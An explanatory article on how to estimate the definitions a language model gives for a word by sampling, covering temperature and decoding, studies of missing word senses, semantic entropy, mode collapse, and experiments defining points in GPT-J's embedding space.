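# Finding out how a language model defines a word by sampling its answers

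## How a language model produces a definition

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A much simpler routine uses the probabilities to pick one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. If someone asks one model fifty times what "crane" means, some replies may describe a bird and others a machine, and the wording may vary even among replies that give the same meaning.

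Sampling definitions means asking a model for a definition many times, or under different settings, to find out which definitions it is most likely to give. People have done this for different reasons. One researcher used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to get definitions for points in the model's internal space that correspond to no word. Judges in the United States have asked chatbots what "landscaping" means. They were all looking for the model's implicit definition, whether or not they called it that. This is the definition, or spread of definitions, that the model is most likely to give when the prompt does not say which meaning to use. The prompt is often a definition prompt, a fixed text that a definition naturally completes, such as "A typical definition of X would be".

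### Tokens, scores and temperature

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or long word is split into several. The model represents each token at its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. In a large model, this list has thousands of numbers, so each token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, though almost all points in that space correspond to no token.

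The embeddings of the prompt then pass through dozens of layers of arithmetic, which mix in information from the surrounding tokens. At the end every token in the vocabulary receives a score. A higher score means a likelier next token, but scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

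Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which divides the scores before they become probabilities.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token gets a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 67% at 1 and 51% at 2. The bottom token's probability rises from under 2% at 0.5 to 19% at 2. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between scores but never changes their ranking.

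Sampling at temperature $T$ amounts to raising each token's temperature-1 probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one. At temperature 0.5, for instance, this means squaring each probability and rescaling. The sampler draws from the probabilities the model computed only at temperature 1.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

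Two further settings cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches $p$. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and top-p is 0.5. A and B add up to 0.5, so the sampler chooses between them and excludes C. Unlike top-k, which always keeps the same number of tokens, top-p keeps few when the model's probabilities are concentrated and many when they are spread out.

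The order of the steps also matters, so two programs with identical settings could draw from different sets of tokens. According to Google Cloud, Google's models make the top-k cut first, then the top-p cut, and apply temperature only to the final draw. Suppose the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, with top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 2. If a program makes the top-p cut first, the top two tokens hold 91% of the probability and the third is removed. If it applies temperature first, the top two hold only 81%, so the third stays, with a probability of 19%.

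### The probability of a whole definition

A definition is a string of tokens, and the model computes each token's probability given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole definition is the product:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The last factor in the product should be the probability that the text stops there. Without it, the product is the total probability of all answers that begin with those words.

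Multiplying token probabilities quickly gives very small numbers. If every token in a twenty-token definition has a probability of 0.8, the whole definition has a probability of about 0.01. Even a definition made up of the most likely token at every step will then appear word for word only about once in a hundred draws. Short definitions have a built-in advantage because fewer probabilities are multiplied. Because the products are so small, software usually adds logarithms instead, and probers often divide the total by the number of tokens before they compare definitions of different lengths. This division helps when the definitions come from one model, but much less when they come from different models, because tokenizers differ. For example, the tokenizer in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic launched in October 2026, produces more tokens for the same text than its predecessor's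 did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it doesn't always find the most probable definition. For example, a toy model might have only six possible definitions of a word. The first token is "a", with probability 0.6, or "the", with probability 0.4. Four continuations can follow "a", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and two can follow "the", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding chooses "a" and produces a definition with probability 0.18, but the most probable definition starts with "the" and has probability 0.36.

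Greedy decoding picks "a", which has a probability of 0.6, over "the", which has 0.4, and then picks the continuation with probability 0.3. The resulting sequence has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. But "the" followed by its more likely continuation has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high. Greedy decoding misses this sequence because it picks the first token without taking the probabilities of the continuations into account and can't change it later.

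Lowering the temperature makes this worse. Many people turn the temperature down in the belief that they are closing in on the model's favourite answer, and in this example they would be moving away from it:

| Definition | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" + first continuation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1 |
| "a" + second continuation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 |
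| "a" + third continuation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 |
| "a" + fourth continuation | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0 |
| "the" + first continuation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| "the" + second continuation | 0.04 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and the 0.9 after "the" becomes 0.99. The better definition therefore has a probability of 0.31 × 0.99, or about 0.30, down from 0.36. As the temperature falls further, the greedy answer becomes more likely than the better definition just above 0.4.

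This happens because temperature acts on each token, not on whole definitions. Squaring the probabilities of the six complete definitions and rescaling them would raise the probability of the better definition to 0.58. No ordinary temperature setting does this, because it would require knowing the probability of every possible definition in advance, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens.

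Top-p can distort the results even more. With top-p at 0.5, "a" reaches the threshold by itself, so the sampler discards "the" and cannot produce the most probable definition at any temperature.

Three methods can reveal a definition that greedy decoding misses. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one. With two, it would keep both "a" and "the" in the example and find the better definition. A definition tree follows the more probable branches from each token and shows the alternatives side by side. One can also draw many samples at temperature 1 and count how often each definition appears. In the toy model, the definition that greedy decoding misses would make up over a third of the sample.

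Greedy decoding may not be repeatable on a commercial service, although looking repeatable is a large part of its appeal. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. Google Cloud makes only a best effort to repeat a reply when the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draws. A common cause of the variation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. The change usually doesn't affect the reply, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the definitions then differ from that token on.

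### Base models and post-trained models

Every language model of this kind computes probabilities in the same way, but what they represent depends on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. Given "A typical definition of X would be", it continues as a document containing those words might. Its probabilities are roughly estimates of how often such text continues in each possible way. It won't necessarily stop after the definition and may go on to a second one or an exercise for schoolchildren, so the prober has to decide where the definition ends, for instance at the first full stop.

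A post-trained model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, typically on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other programs give to its answers. This training changes the token scores but not the softmax. A high probability now reflects, at least partly, what earned a good rating in an assistant's reply. If the people who rated answers liked short dictionary-style definitions with the most common sense first, such definitions will be probable, even if the documents in the original collection used the word in several other ways. Post-training also tends to narrow the range of answers, which matters a lot for words with more than one sense.

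Even when a base model and a post-trained model share most of their training, their definitions are evidence of slightly different things. The base model's definition is closer to showing how similar text continues, and the post-trained model's is closer to showing what the assistant would reply. A judge who wants to know how people use a word has more reason to care about the base model's definition, while someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will tell its users needs the post-trained model's.

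### Three things a prober may want

"What does the model think this word means?" can mean at least three things, and sampling settings that suit one meaning can give bad results for another.

Some probers want the single most likely answer. As the toy model shows, neither greedy decoding nor a low temperature is guaranteed to find it. The most likely wording also may not have the most likely meaning. Suppose the four definitions that begin with "a" all describe a bird, and the two that begin with "the" describe a machine. The most likely string, with a probability of 0.36, describes the machine, but the bird definitions have a total probability of 0.60 and the machine definitions only 0.40. Greedy decoding, which missed the most likely string, would have picked the most likely meaning by luck. A prober therefore has to decide whether to count strings or meanings, and counting meanings requires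 a person or another program to judge which wordings amount to the same definition.

Other probers want to know how much probability the model gives to the bird, to the machine, and to senses nobody expected. The right settings for this are temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p cutoff, because any others distort the model's own probabilities. In the toy model, a prober who sampled at temperature 0.2 would estimate the bird's probability at 88%.

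Still others want the meaning that guides the model's use of the word in tasks other than defining it. For example, a model can answer whether a paved terrace counts as landscaping without producing a definition. Nothing in the mathematics requires that answer to match the definition the same model gives, because the two are continuations of different prompts and the model computes each set of probabilities separately. One would expect them to agree most of the time, since the same parameters produce both and the training text mostly uses words in line with their definitions. But that expectation needs to be checked against the model's behaviour, and choosing a different temperature can't do this.

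An implicit definition includes the model's most likely answer and the spread of probability across its possible answers. Evidence is needed to determine whether it also reveals the meaning that guides how the model uses the word. An implicit definition always depends on the prompt. A model can assign different probabilities to answers after "X means" than after "A typical definition of X would be", even though both prompts leave the sense of X equally open.

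### What users of current models can set and see

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone who downloads one can set the temperature and read the probability of every token. As of 2026, users of the leading commercial models have few of these controls left.

Anthropic has removed most of the controls that help with sampling definitions from its newer models. Requests to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The model also rejects prefilling, where the user writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there. This makes probing harder, because prefilling was the obvious way to give a definition prompt to a post-trained model. Smaller Claude models are also moving away from these options, and on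 Haiku 5.5, sampling settings and prefilled text can each produce an error. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a custom temperature. The reply format in Anthropic's *Create a Message* has fields for the text and token counts but none for token probabilities.

OpenAI is slightly less restrictive. Its GPT-6 models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model writes to itself before it answers. Unless the effort is "none", users must remove temperature, top-p and the request for log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The two strongest models in that guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a prober who can make do with one of those may still be able to sample in the old way.

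Google (2026) declared temperature, top-p and top-k deprecated in its Gemini interface on 21 July. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for these settings. They do return an error if a request sets a custom frequency or presence penalty, which discourages repetition. An experimenter could therefore set the temperature to zero, receive no error message, and wrongly publish the results as greedy decoding.

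Fixed sampling settings limit some uses more than others. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, though either can be left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. These limits rule out greedy decoding but are close to what someone studying the spread of answers would choose. Kimi K2.6 is less suited to that purpose on Moonshot AI's own service, where the company fixes top-p at 0.95. This excludes the least likely tokens at each step, along with any unusual definitions that begin with them.

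Reasoning before the answer complicates things further, and on Fable 5.2 users cannot turn it off. If $r$ stands for a passage of reasoning and $d$ for a definition, then

$$P(d \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\,P(d \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

where the sum runs over every passage the model might write. Suppose the model has just reasoned its way to the bird. The tokens of the bird definition will then have probabilities close to one, even if half of all passages would have led to the machine. Token probabilities for the final answer, where a service provides them at all, would make the model look far more settled than it is.

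The remaining way to estimate a definition's probability is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often that definition appears. This works on any model that answers questions, but a precise estimate takes many calls. In a hundred independent calls, a definition with a true probability of 0.36 will appear about 36 times, give or take 5. Reliably distinguishing it from a definition with a probability of 0.30 takes several hundred calls.

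## Which sense of an ordinary word a model gives

Many everyday words have several senses, and a definition can leave some of them out without being wrong. In *Word Definitions from Large Language Models*, Pham, Wong and colleagues (2023) first asked whether models' definitions were correct at all. They took 2,512 English words, from very frequent to fairly rare, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, define each one twice, once with the prompt "What is the meaning of this word?" and once with "Define this word." They compared the answers with the entries in WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com using SBERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two lists served as a measure of how much two definitions differed.

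Switching between the two prompts hardly changed the distances. Definitions of common words differed most from the dictionaries. For GPT-4's answers to the first prompt, the average distance from Merriam-Webster was 0.37 for common words and 0.29 for the rest. This may be because common words tend to have more senses, but an average distance doesn't show whether an answer left out a sense or worded it differently.

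Pham and colleagues also checked by hand the 50 pairs in which GPT-4's definition was furthest from Merriam-Webster's. GPT-4 gave no definition for two of the words, "cordier" and "imon", while GPT-3.5 gave none for 16. Of the 48 definitions GPT-4 did give, 47 agreed with the dictionary. The exception was "Acton", which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person.

So even in 2023, a good model rarely got a word plainly wrong, and those models are now long out of date. The answer for "Acton" is hardly an error either, since the name belongs to both places and people. But a single answer to each prompt doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have described the person one time in three or never.

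### Simple language and missing senses

In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) studied words with more than one meaning. They selected 164 English nouns whose senses are clearly distinct in WordNet and that appear in at least two of those senses in a collection of hand-labelled text. They gave five models three prompts: "What is the definition of 'word'?", the same question with "in simple language" added, and "Explain 'word' like I am 5 years old."

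A reply counted as complete if it gave every sense, said there were other senses, or asked which context the user had in mind. The table shows the percentage of complete replies.

| Model | Plain question | Simple language | Like I am 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80 | 37 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 69 | 25 | 2 |

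GPT-4o mini defined "bat" as both the animal and the piece of sports equipment when the question was plain, but only as the animal when it had to use simple language. When models dropped senses, they mostly kept the more common ones. Even with the plain question, only 37% to 54% of replies covered every sense. The table makes these replies look more thorough because a reply counted as complete if it merely mentioned that other meanings exist.

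The models could still give the missing senses. When Ellinger and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" to the prompts, Llama 4 Maverick's rate for the five-year-old's explanation rose from about 3% to 54%. GPT-4o mini's rate on the plain question fell by 17 points, but this is partly due to the scoring. The model covered more senses than before but mentioned far less often that there were others.

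Evidence from further training supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of replies, each with one complete and one incomplete definition, covering 63 words. On words outside that training, its rate for simple language rose from 50% to 76%. The model couldn't have learned the senses of those words from the pairs, so it must have had many of them already. In *It Depends* (2025), a model trained on a different task, working out what an ambiguous expression refers to, also became more likely in most settings to acknowledge several senses.

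GPT-4o mini scored the replies. It agreed with a human reader on 93% of replies about whether they gave one definition or several, but on only 86% about whether they acknowledged other senses. Nobody checked whether the definitions were true. Still, the drop from one prompt to the next is much too large for scoring errors to explain.

Anyone sampling definitions should therefore account for the style of the prompt. Asking for a short or simple definition favours the most common sense, and "A typical definition of X would be" probably does too, since it asks for one definition. The language of the prompt can matter as much. When asked the plain question, Llama 3.1 8B gave or acknowledged several senses for 97% of words in English, but only 15% in French and 6% in Russian.

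A sensible procedure uses two prompts. The first asks for all the senses of the word, which shows what to look for. The second asks for one definition and is sampled many times, which shows how often each sense comes up. The list from the first prompt needs checking, because models often split one sense in two. Among replies to the plain question that gave several definitions, more than half included at least two that matched the same WordNet sense.

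### From repeated answers to an estimate

Each request should start a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Where the service allows it, the temperature should be 1, with no cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens. The researcher then has perhaps a hundred definitions, few of them identical, and has to sort them by meaning before counting them.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to do this by program. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model judges every implication, and its verdicts on whether two answers meant the same were right 93% to 96% of the time when the researchers checked 300 answers by hand. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. Kuhn and colleagues then computed the entropy over meanings, which they called semantic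 entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. $H$ is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the two "Paris" answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

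The original method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services no longer provide. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that counting the answers in each group works about as well. They used ten answers per question to predict which of a model's answers were wrong. Semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, so all hundred definitions may give the same sense even if hardly anybody uses it.

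Strict two-way implication often separates definitions that give the same sense. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, it separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year. Definitions of "crane" would often have the same problem. "A tall wading bird" and "a grey bird with a long neck" both describe the bird, but neither implies the other. It makes more sense to have the judge decide whether two definitions give the same sense.

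A prober can also group answers by the distance between their lists of numbers, much as the dictionary comparison did. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does this after attaching the question to each answer, because a short answer may mean little alone. Ellinger and colleagues instead matched each definition to the closest sense in WordNet. That makes results easy to compare between models, but it cannot record a sense that WordNet lacks, and the prober may be looking for such unexpected senses.

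After grouping, the estimate is simple. If $k$ of $n$ definitions give a sense, its estimated probability is $\hat p = k/n$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 80 of 100 sampled definitions of "crane" describe the bird, the model gives that sense an estimated 80% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many samples.

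This error covers only chance variation in sampling. Suppose the true split between bird and machine is 80 to 20 and the grouping program puts 5% of definitions in the wrong group. The bird's share will then come out at 77% on average, however many samples the prober takes. Checking a few dozen definitions by hand is usually a better use of time than collecting another thousand.

Rare senses need more samples than people tend to expect. A sense with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of not appearing in $n$ samples. If its probability is 3%, twenty samples will miss it 54% of the time, and it takes 99 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sense that doesn't appear in twenty samples could easily have a probability of 10%.

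Missing senses also make a model look more settled than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that counting groups in small samples, including the usual ten answers, underestimates semantic entropy on average. They borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. If $f_1$ is the number of senses that turned up exactly once, the senses seen so far hold roughly this share of the probability:

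$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose that, of twenty definitions of "crane", 15 describe the bird, 3 the machine, one the stretching of the neck and one the surname. Two senses appeared only once, so $\hat C$ is 0.9, and senses that haven't appeared yet may account for about 10% of the probability. Dividing the four observed senses by 0.9 gives an estimate of 4.4 senses in total, so there may well be a fifth. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but the prober can use them to decide whether to keep sampling, which is usually worthwhile when several senses have appeared only once.

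### Why post-trained models repeat themselves

A chatbot sampled a hundred times may give the same sense every time, even for a word with several common senses. Post-training often concentrates a model's answers on a few possibilities, an effect that researchers call mode collapse. *PRISM* (2026) points out that the range of answers depends on the training data and the model's parameters as well as the sampling settings.

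*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers during post-training to prefer text that feels familiar. The researchers tested for this bias with 6,874 pairs of rated answers, where both answers in a pair had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability more helpful. This held for two different base models.

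Zhang and colleagues then worked out what this preference does to a model. They assume that an answer's reward is its real quality $r(y)$ plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability in the base model. Post-training maximises the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

$$P(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

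When several answers are equally good, only the exponent $\gamma$ matters. It is greater than 1 whenever raters favour familiar text, which makes probable answers even more probable at the expense of improbable ones. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

For definitions, this can change which sense is most probable, as well as exaggerate an existing lead. In the toy model with six definitions, the bird sense has 60% of the probability, spread over four wordings, while the machine sense has 40%, nearly all of it on one wording. If all six definitions are equally good and $\gamma$ is 2, the machine sense ends up with 59% and the bird sense with 41%. The order changes only because the machine sense has a standard wording and the bird sense doesn't. Post-training may therefore change the ranking of a word's senses, so a prober can't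 rely on that ranking to show how the original documents used the word.

The derivation is idealised, and raters may also have good reason to prefer the most common sense, since most users want it. But the narrowing is easy to observe. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by one model family, Tulu-3, differed from each other at successive stages of training. The score was 45% for the base model, 21% after training on example answers, and 11% after training on preferences.

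Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found a similar pattern in tasks closer to word meaning. They compared five pairs of small models, where only one model in each pair had gone through preference training. The models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and judged questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Preference training generally reduced the variety between simulated people. None of the ten models matched the variety among real people, even when the researchers raised the temperature or assigned the model a different persona for each simulated person. A hundred samples from a model are thus a poor substitute for a survey of a hundred speakers, and 95 samples describing the bird wouldn't show that 95% of people would describe it.

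Narrowing isn't inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), answers can instead be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. If a developer has published both versions of a model, the prober can sample definitions from each and compare them.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no access to the base model. The user asks for several answers at once and a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a very typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set, closer to what the base model learned.

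On poems, stories and jokes, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and larger models gained more. In the Tulu-3 test, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for direct prompting. It also works on services that fix the temperature and hide token probabilities.

The experiment most relevant to definitions had models name US states. When asked directly, they kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text. If this also held for word senses, asking a model for five definitions of "crane" with probabilities could give a fair picture of how people use the word in written English. But none of these experiments tested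 definitions, and word senses are much harder to count in a corpus than state names.

Asking for many answers at once can help even without the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared 18 models on questions with many good answers. A single request for as many valid answers as possible produced a more varied set than requests for one or two answers at a time. A plain request for all the senses of a word should therefore turn up more of them than repeated requests for one.

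The probability a model states for an answer can differ a lot from the probability with which it gives that answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and asked it to toss the coin. The probability that it would answer heads was 68%. Yet the same model could correctly state the distribution for most kinds they tried. The best method that didn't involve further training removed only 19% of the error, and larger models without that training did no better.

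*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the probabilities a model writes down change from one request to the next. Nine open models wrote out how likely people were to make various choices, such as where to fly. The most probable options were stable across answers, but the less probable ones varied. For trips from Indianapolis, one Llama model named 19 destinations in its first answer and 32 over twenty answers, while its most probable destinations settled quickly. Someone who asks a model how likely each sense of a word is can expect the main senses to be clear after a few answers, but shouldn't put much weight on a sense listed at 2%.

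Huang and colleagues also found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. That is a good reason to sample more than one model, but the finding may not hold for definitions, where adding "in simple language" to the prompt removed between 47% and 72% of a model's complete replies.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that distributions a model writes out tended to match data on human behaviour more accurately than distributions built up from its repeated single answers. So if a model writes that "crane" means the bird 60% of the time, but describes the bird in 95 of 100 separate replies, the 60% is probably the better guide to how people use the word, and the 95% is the better guide to what the next user will read.

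*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues checked written probabilities against how often answers occur in text, not against the chance that something is true. So the 60% is at best an estimate of how often "crane" means the bird across many documents. In a sentence about a building site, the chance that it means the bird is close to zero.

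## Definitions for points where no word exists

In 2023 and 2024, Matthew Watkins asked GPT-J to define points in its embedding space that don't correspond to any token. He couldn't use a dictionary to see which senses the model had left out, as one can for a word like "crane". The answers read like dictionary entries, and a surprising number of them described people who do or don't belong to some group.

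The idea came out of a study of spelling. Watkins had found a direction in GPT-J's embedding space for each first letter, and shifting a word's embedding against that direction could make the model name the wrong letter. After a small shift to the embedding of "hatred", GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, but after a larger one it gave "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Shifts in random directions had the same effect, so the letter directions weren't the cause. According to *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), the first of Watkins's posts on the subject, the definition depended on how far the embedding ended up from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings.

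### Making a ghost token

GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, and the embedding of each one is a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists form a table with one row per token, which anyone who has downloaded the model can edit. Watkins's procedure has five steps:

1. Average all the rows to find the centroid.
2. Pick a random direction and move a set distance from the centroid. This gives a new list of 4,096 numbers.
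3. Overwrite one token's row with the new list. That token is now a ghost token.
4. Put the ghost token in the place of X in the prompt "A typical definition of 'X' is".
5. Let the model continue the text at temperature zero.

GPT-J processes an edited row exactly as it would an original one. It could continue the prompt with "unknown", but in a base model's training documents, a definition usually follows those words.

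At temperature zero, the model gives each point only one definition, so the variety in Watkins's results comes from drawing many points. The results don't show whether another definition was almost as likely as the one the model gave.

### From the centroid outwards

About 95% of GPT-J's tokens are at a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 from the centroid. Watkins drew 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, ranging from very close to more than 10,000. He then sorted the 11,200 definitions by keywords such as "member" and "hole".

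At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of 0.5, most definitions were some version of "a person who is a member of a group". At a distance of about 1, where the real tokens are, group membership was still a dominant theme, along with power over others, states of being and the ability to do something. Watkins later sampled 1,000 more points at about this distance, and 94% of the answers fit those themes or began with "to make".

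Further out, the definitions became more varied and much stranger. Royalty, religious orders and holes appeared, then animals from a distance of about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4. Between roughly 2 and 200, many definitions described small things, often round or flat and sometimes yellowish white. The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the zone of real tokens. Beyond about 500, they again described people in groups united by a common characteristic.

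Random points are only half of the evidence. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins chose ten ordinary words and moved along a straight line from the centroid through each word's embedding and out the other side. These are the main stages for "broccoli":

| Distance from the centroid | GPT-J's definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.197 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.296 | a member of a group of people who are all the same |
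| 0.394 to 0.502 | a member of a group whose people belong to no other group |
| 0.512 to 0.5256 | a member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.5258 to 0.532 | garden vegetable |
| 0.542 to 0.581 | a vegetable of the cabbage family |
| 0.896 to 0.996 (includes the word itself) | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9 to 94.2 | a vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 128.5 to 145.40 | a small, green, edible vegetable with a pungent smell |
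| 145.44 to 172.7 | a member of a group with common attitudes and beliefs |
| 400 to 1,000 | a member of a group with a common characteristic |

The definitions still describe the vegetable from about 0.53 to 145. So a point's definition can carry information about it, provided the point lies in the direction of a word.

Greedy decoding could explain the sudden jumps between definitions. Between 145.40 and 145.44, the definition changes from a green vegetable to a group of believers, although the embedding has hardly moved. Greedy decoding would produce such a jump whenever a different token becomes the most probable. If "small" is slightly more probable than "person" after the opening "a", the answer is the vegetable, and a tiny shift that reverses their order produces the group. Sampling at temperature 1 would probably have produced a mixture of both definitions on either side of the border.

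For some words, GPT-J blended the two kinds of answer. At about 0.5 on the line through "Laos", it defined the point as a person who is not a member of the Lao People's Revolutionary Party. At 123.5, it defined the point as a member of the Communist Party of Laos. Both definitions were about membership in a group, and the embedding determined which group.

Watkins also sampled definitions at points between pairs of words. The definition usually switched from one word's meaning to the other's about halfway, often with something generic in between. Halfway from "London" to "transistor", GPT-J's definition was of people in authority over another group. But at one point between "Laos" and "trumpet", the definition was an instrument of the trumpet family used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

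### Fifteen more models

In April 2024, Watkins repeated the survey on fifteen other open base models, with 50 points at each distance. The models were two sizes of GPT-2, seven Pythia models, four OpenLLaMA models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) reports definitions about group membership from all fifteen. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, produced an identical sentence that began "a person who is not a member of" and named the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Nine described a person who is not a member of the clergy.

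Watkins called this an unexpected kind of universality, and it does rule out a quirk of GPT-J. It's weaker evidence that the models organise meaning in the same way, because GPT-J and the Pythia models learned from versions of the same text collection and all sixteen models answered by greedy decoding. A commenter on the post pointed out that greedy decoding can choose early words that leave few plausible continuations. "A person who is not a member of the" is a safe opening for almost any definition, "Church" is a likely next word, and few organisations have names that continue "Church of". The Latter-day Saints also ask people to use the full name of their church when they refer to its members.

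A test with the base version of GPT-4 fits this account. Given the opening "a person who is not a member of the Church" and sampled at temperature 0.5, the model named the Latter-day Saints in more than 30% of its continuations and the Church of England in almost all the others. The eight identical sentences may therefore come from a short list of likely continuations, and greedy decoding shows only the top one.

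### Distance, angle and shells

Several readers objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalization. Before a layer of GPT-J processes a token's list of numbers, the model subtracts the list's average and rescales the list to a standard magnitude. The layer therefore receives the list's direction but not its original magnitude.

This changes what distance from the centroid means. The centroid lies 1.718 from the origin, the point where all 4,096 numbers are zero. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any other given direction. Moving a distance $d$ from the centroid therefore turns the list, as measured from the origin, by an angle of about

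$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{d}{1.718}\right)$$

That is 3° at a distance of 0.1, 30° at 1, 71° at 5, 89° at 100 and 89.9° at 1,000. Points very close to the centroid all give the first layer nearly the same input, so, as expected, they get nearly the same definition.

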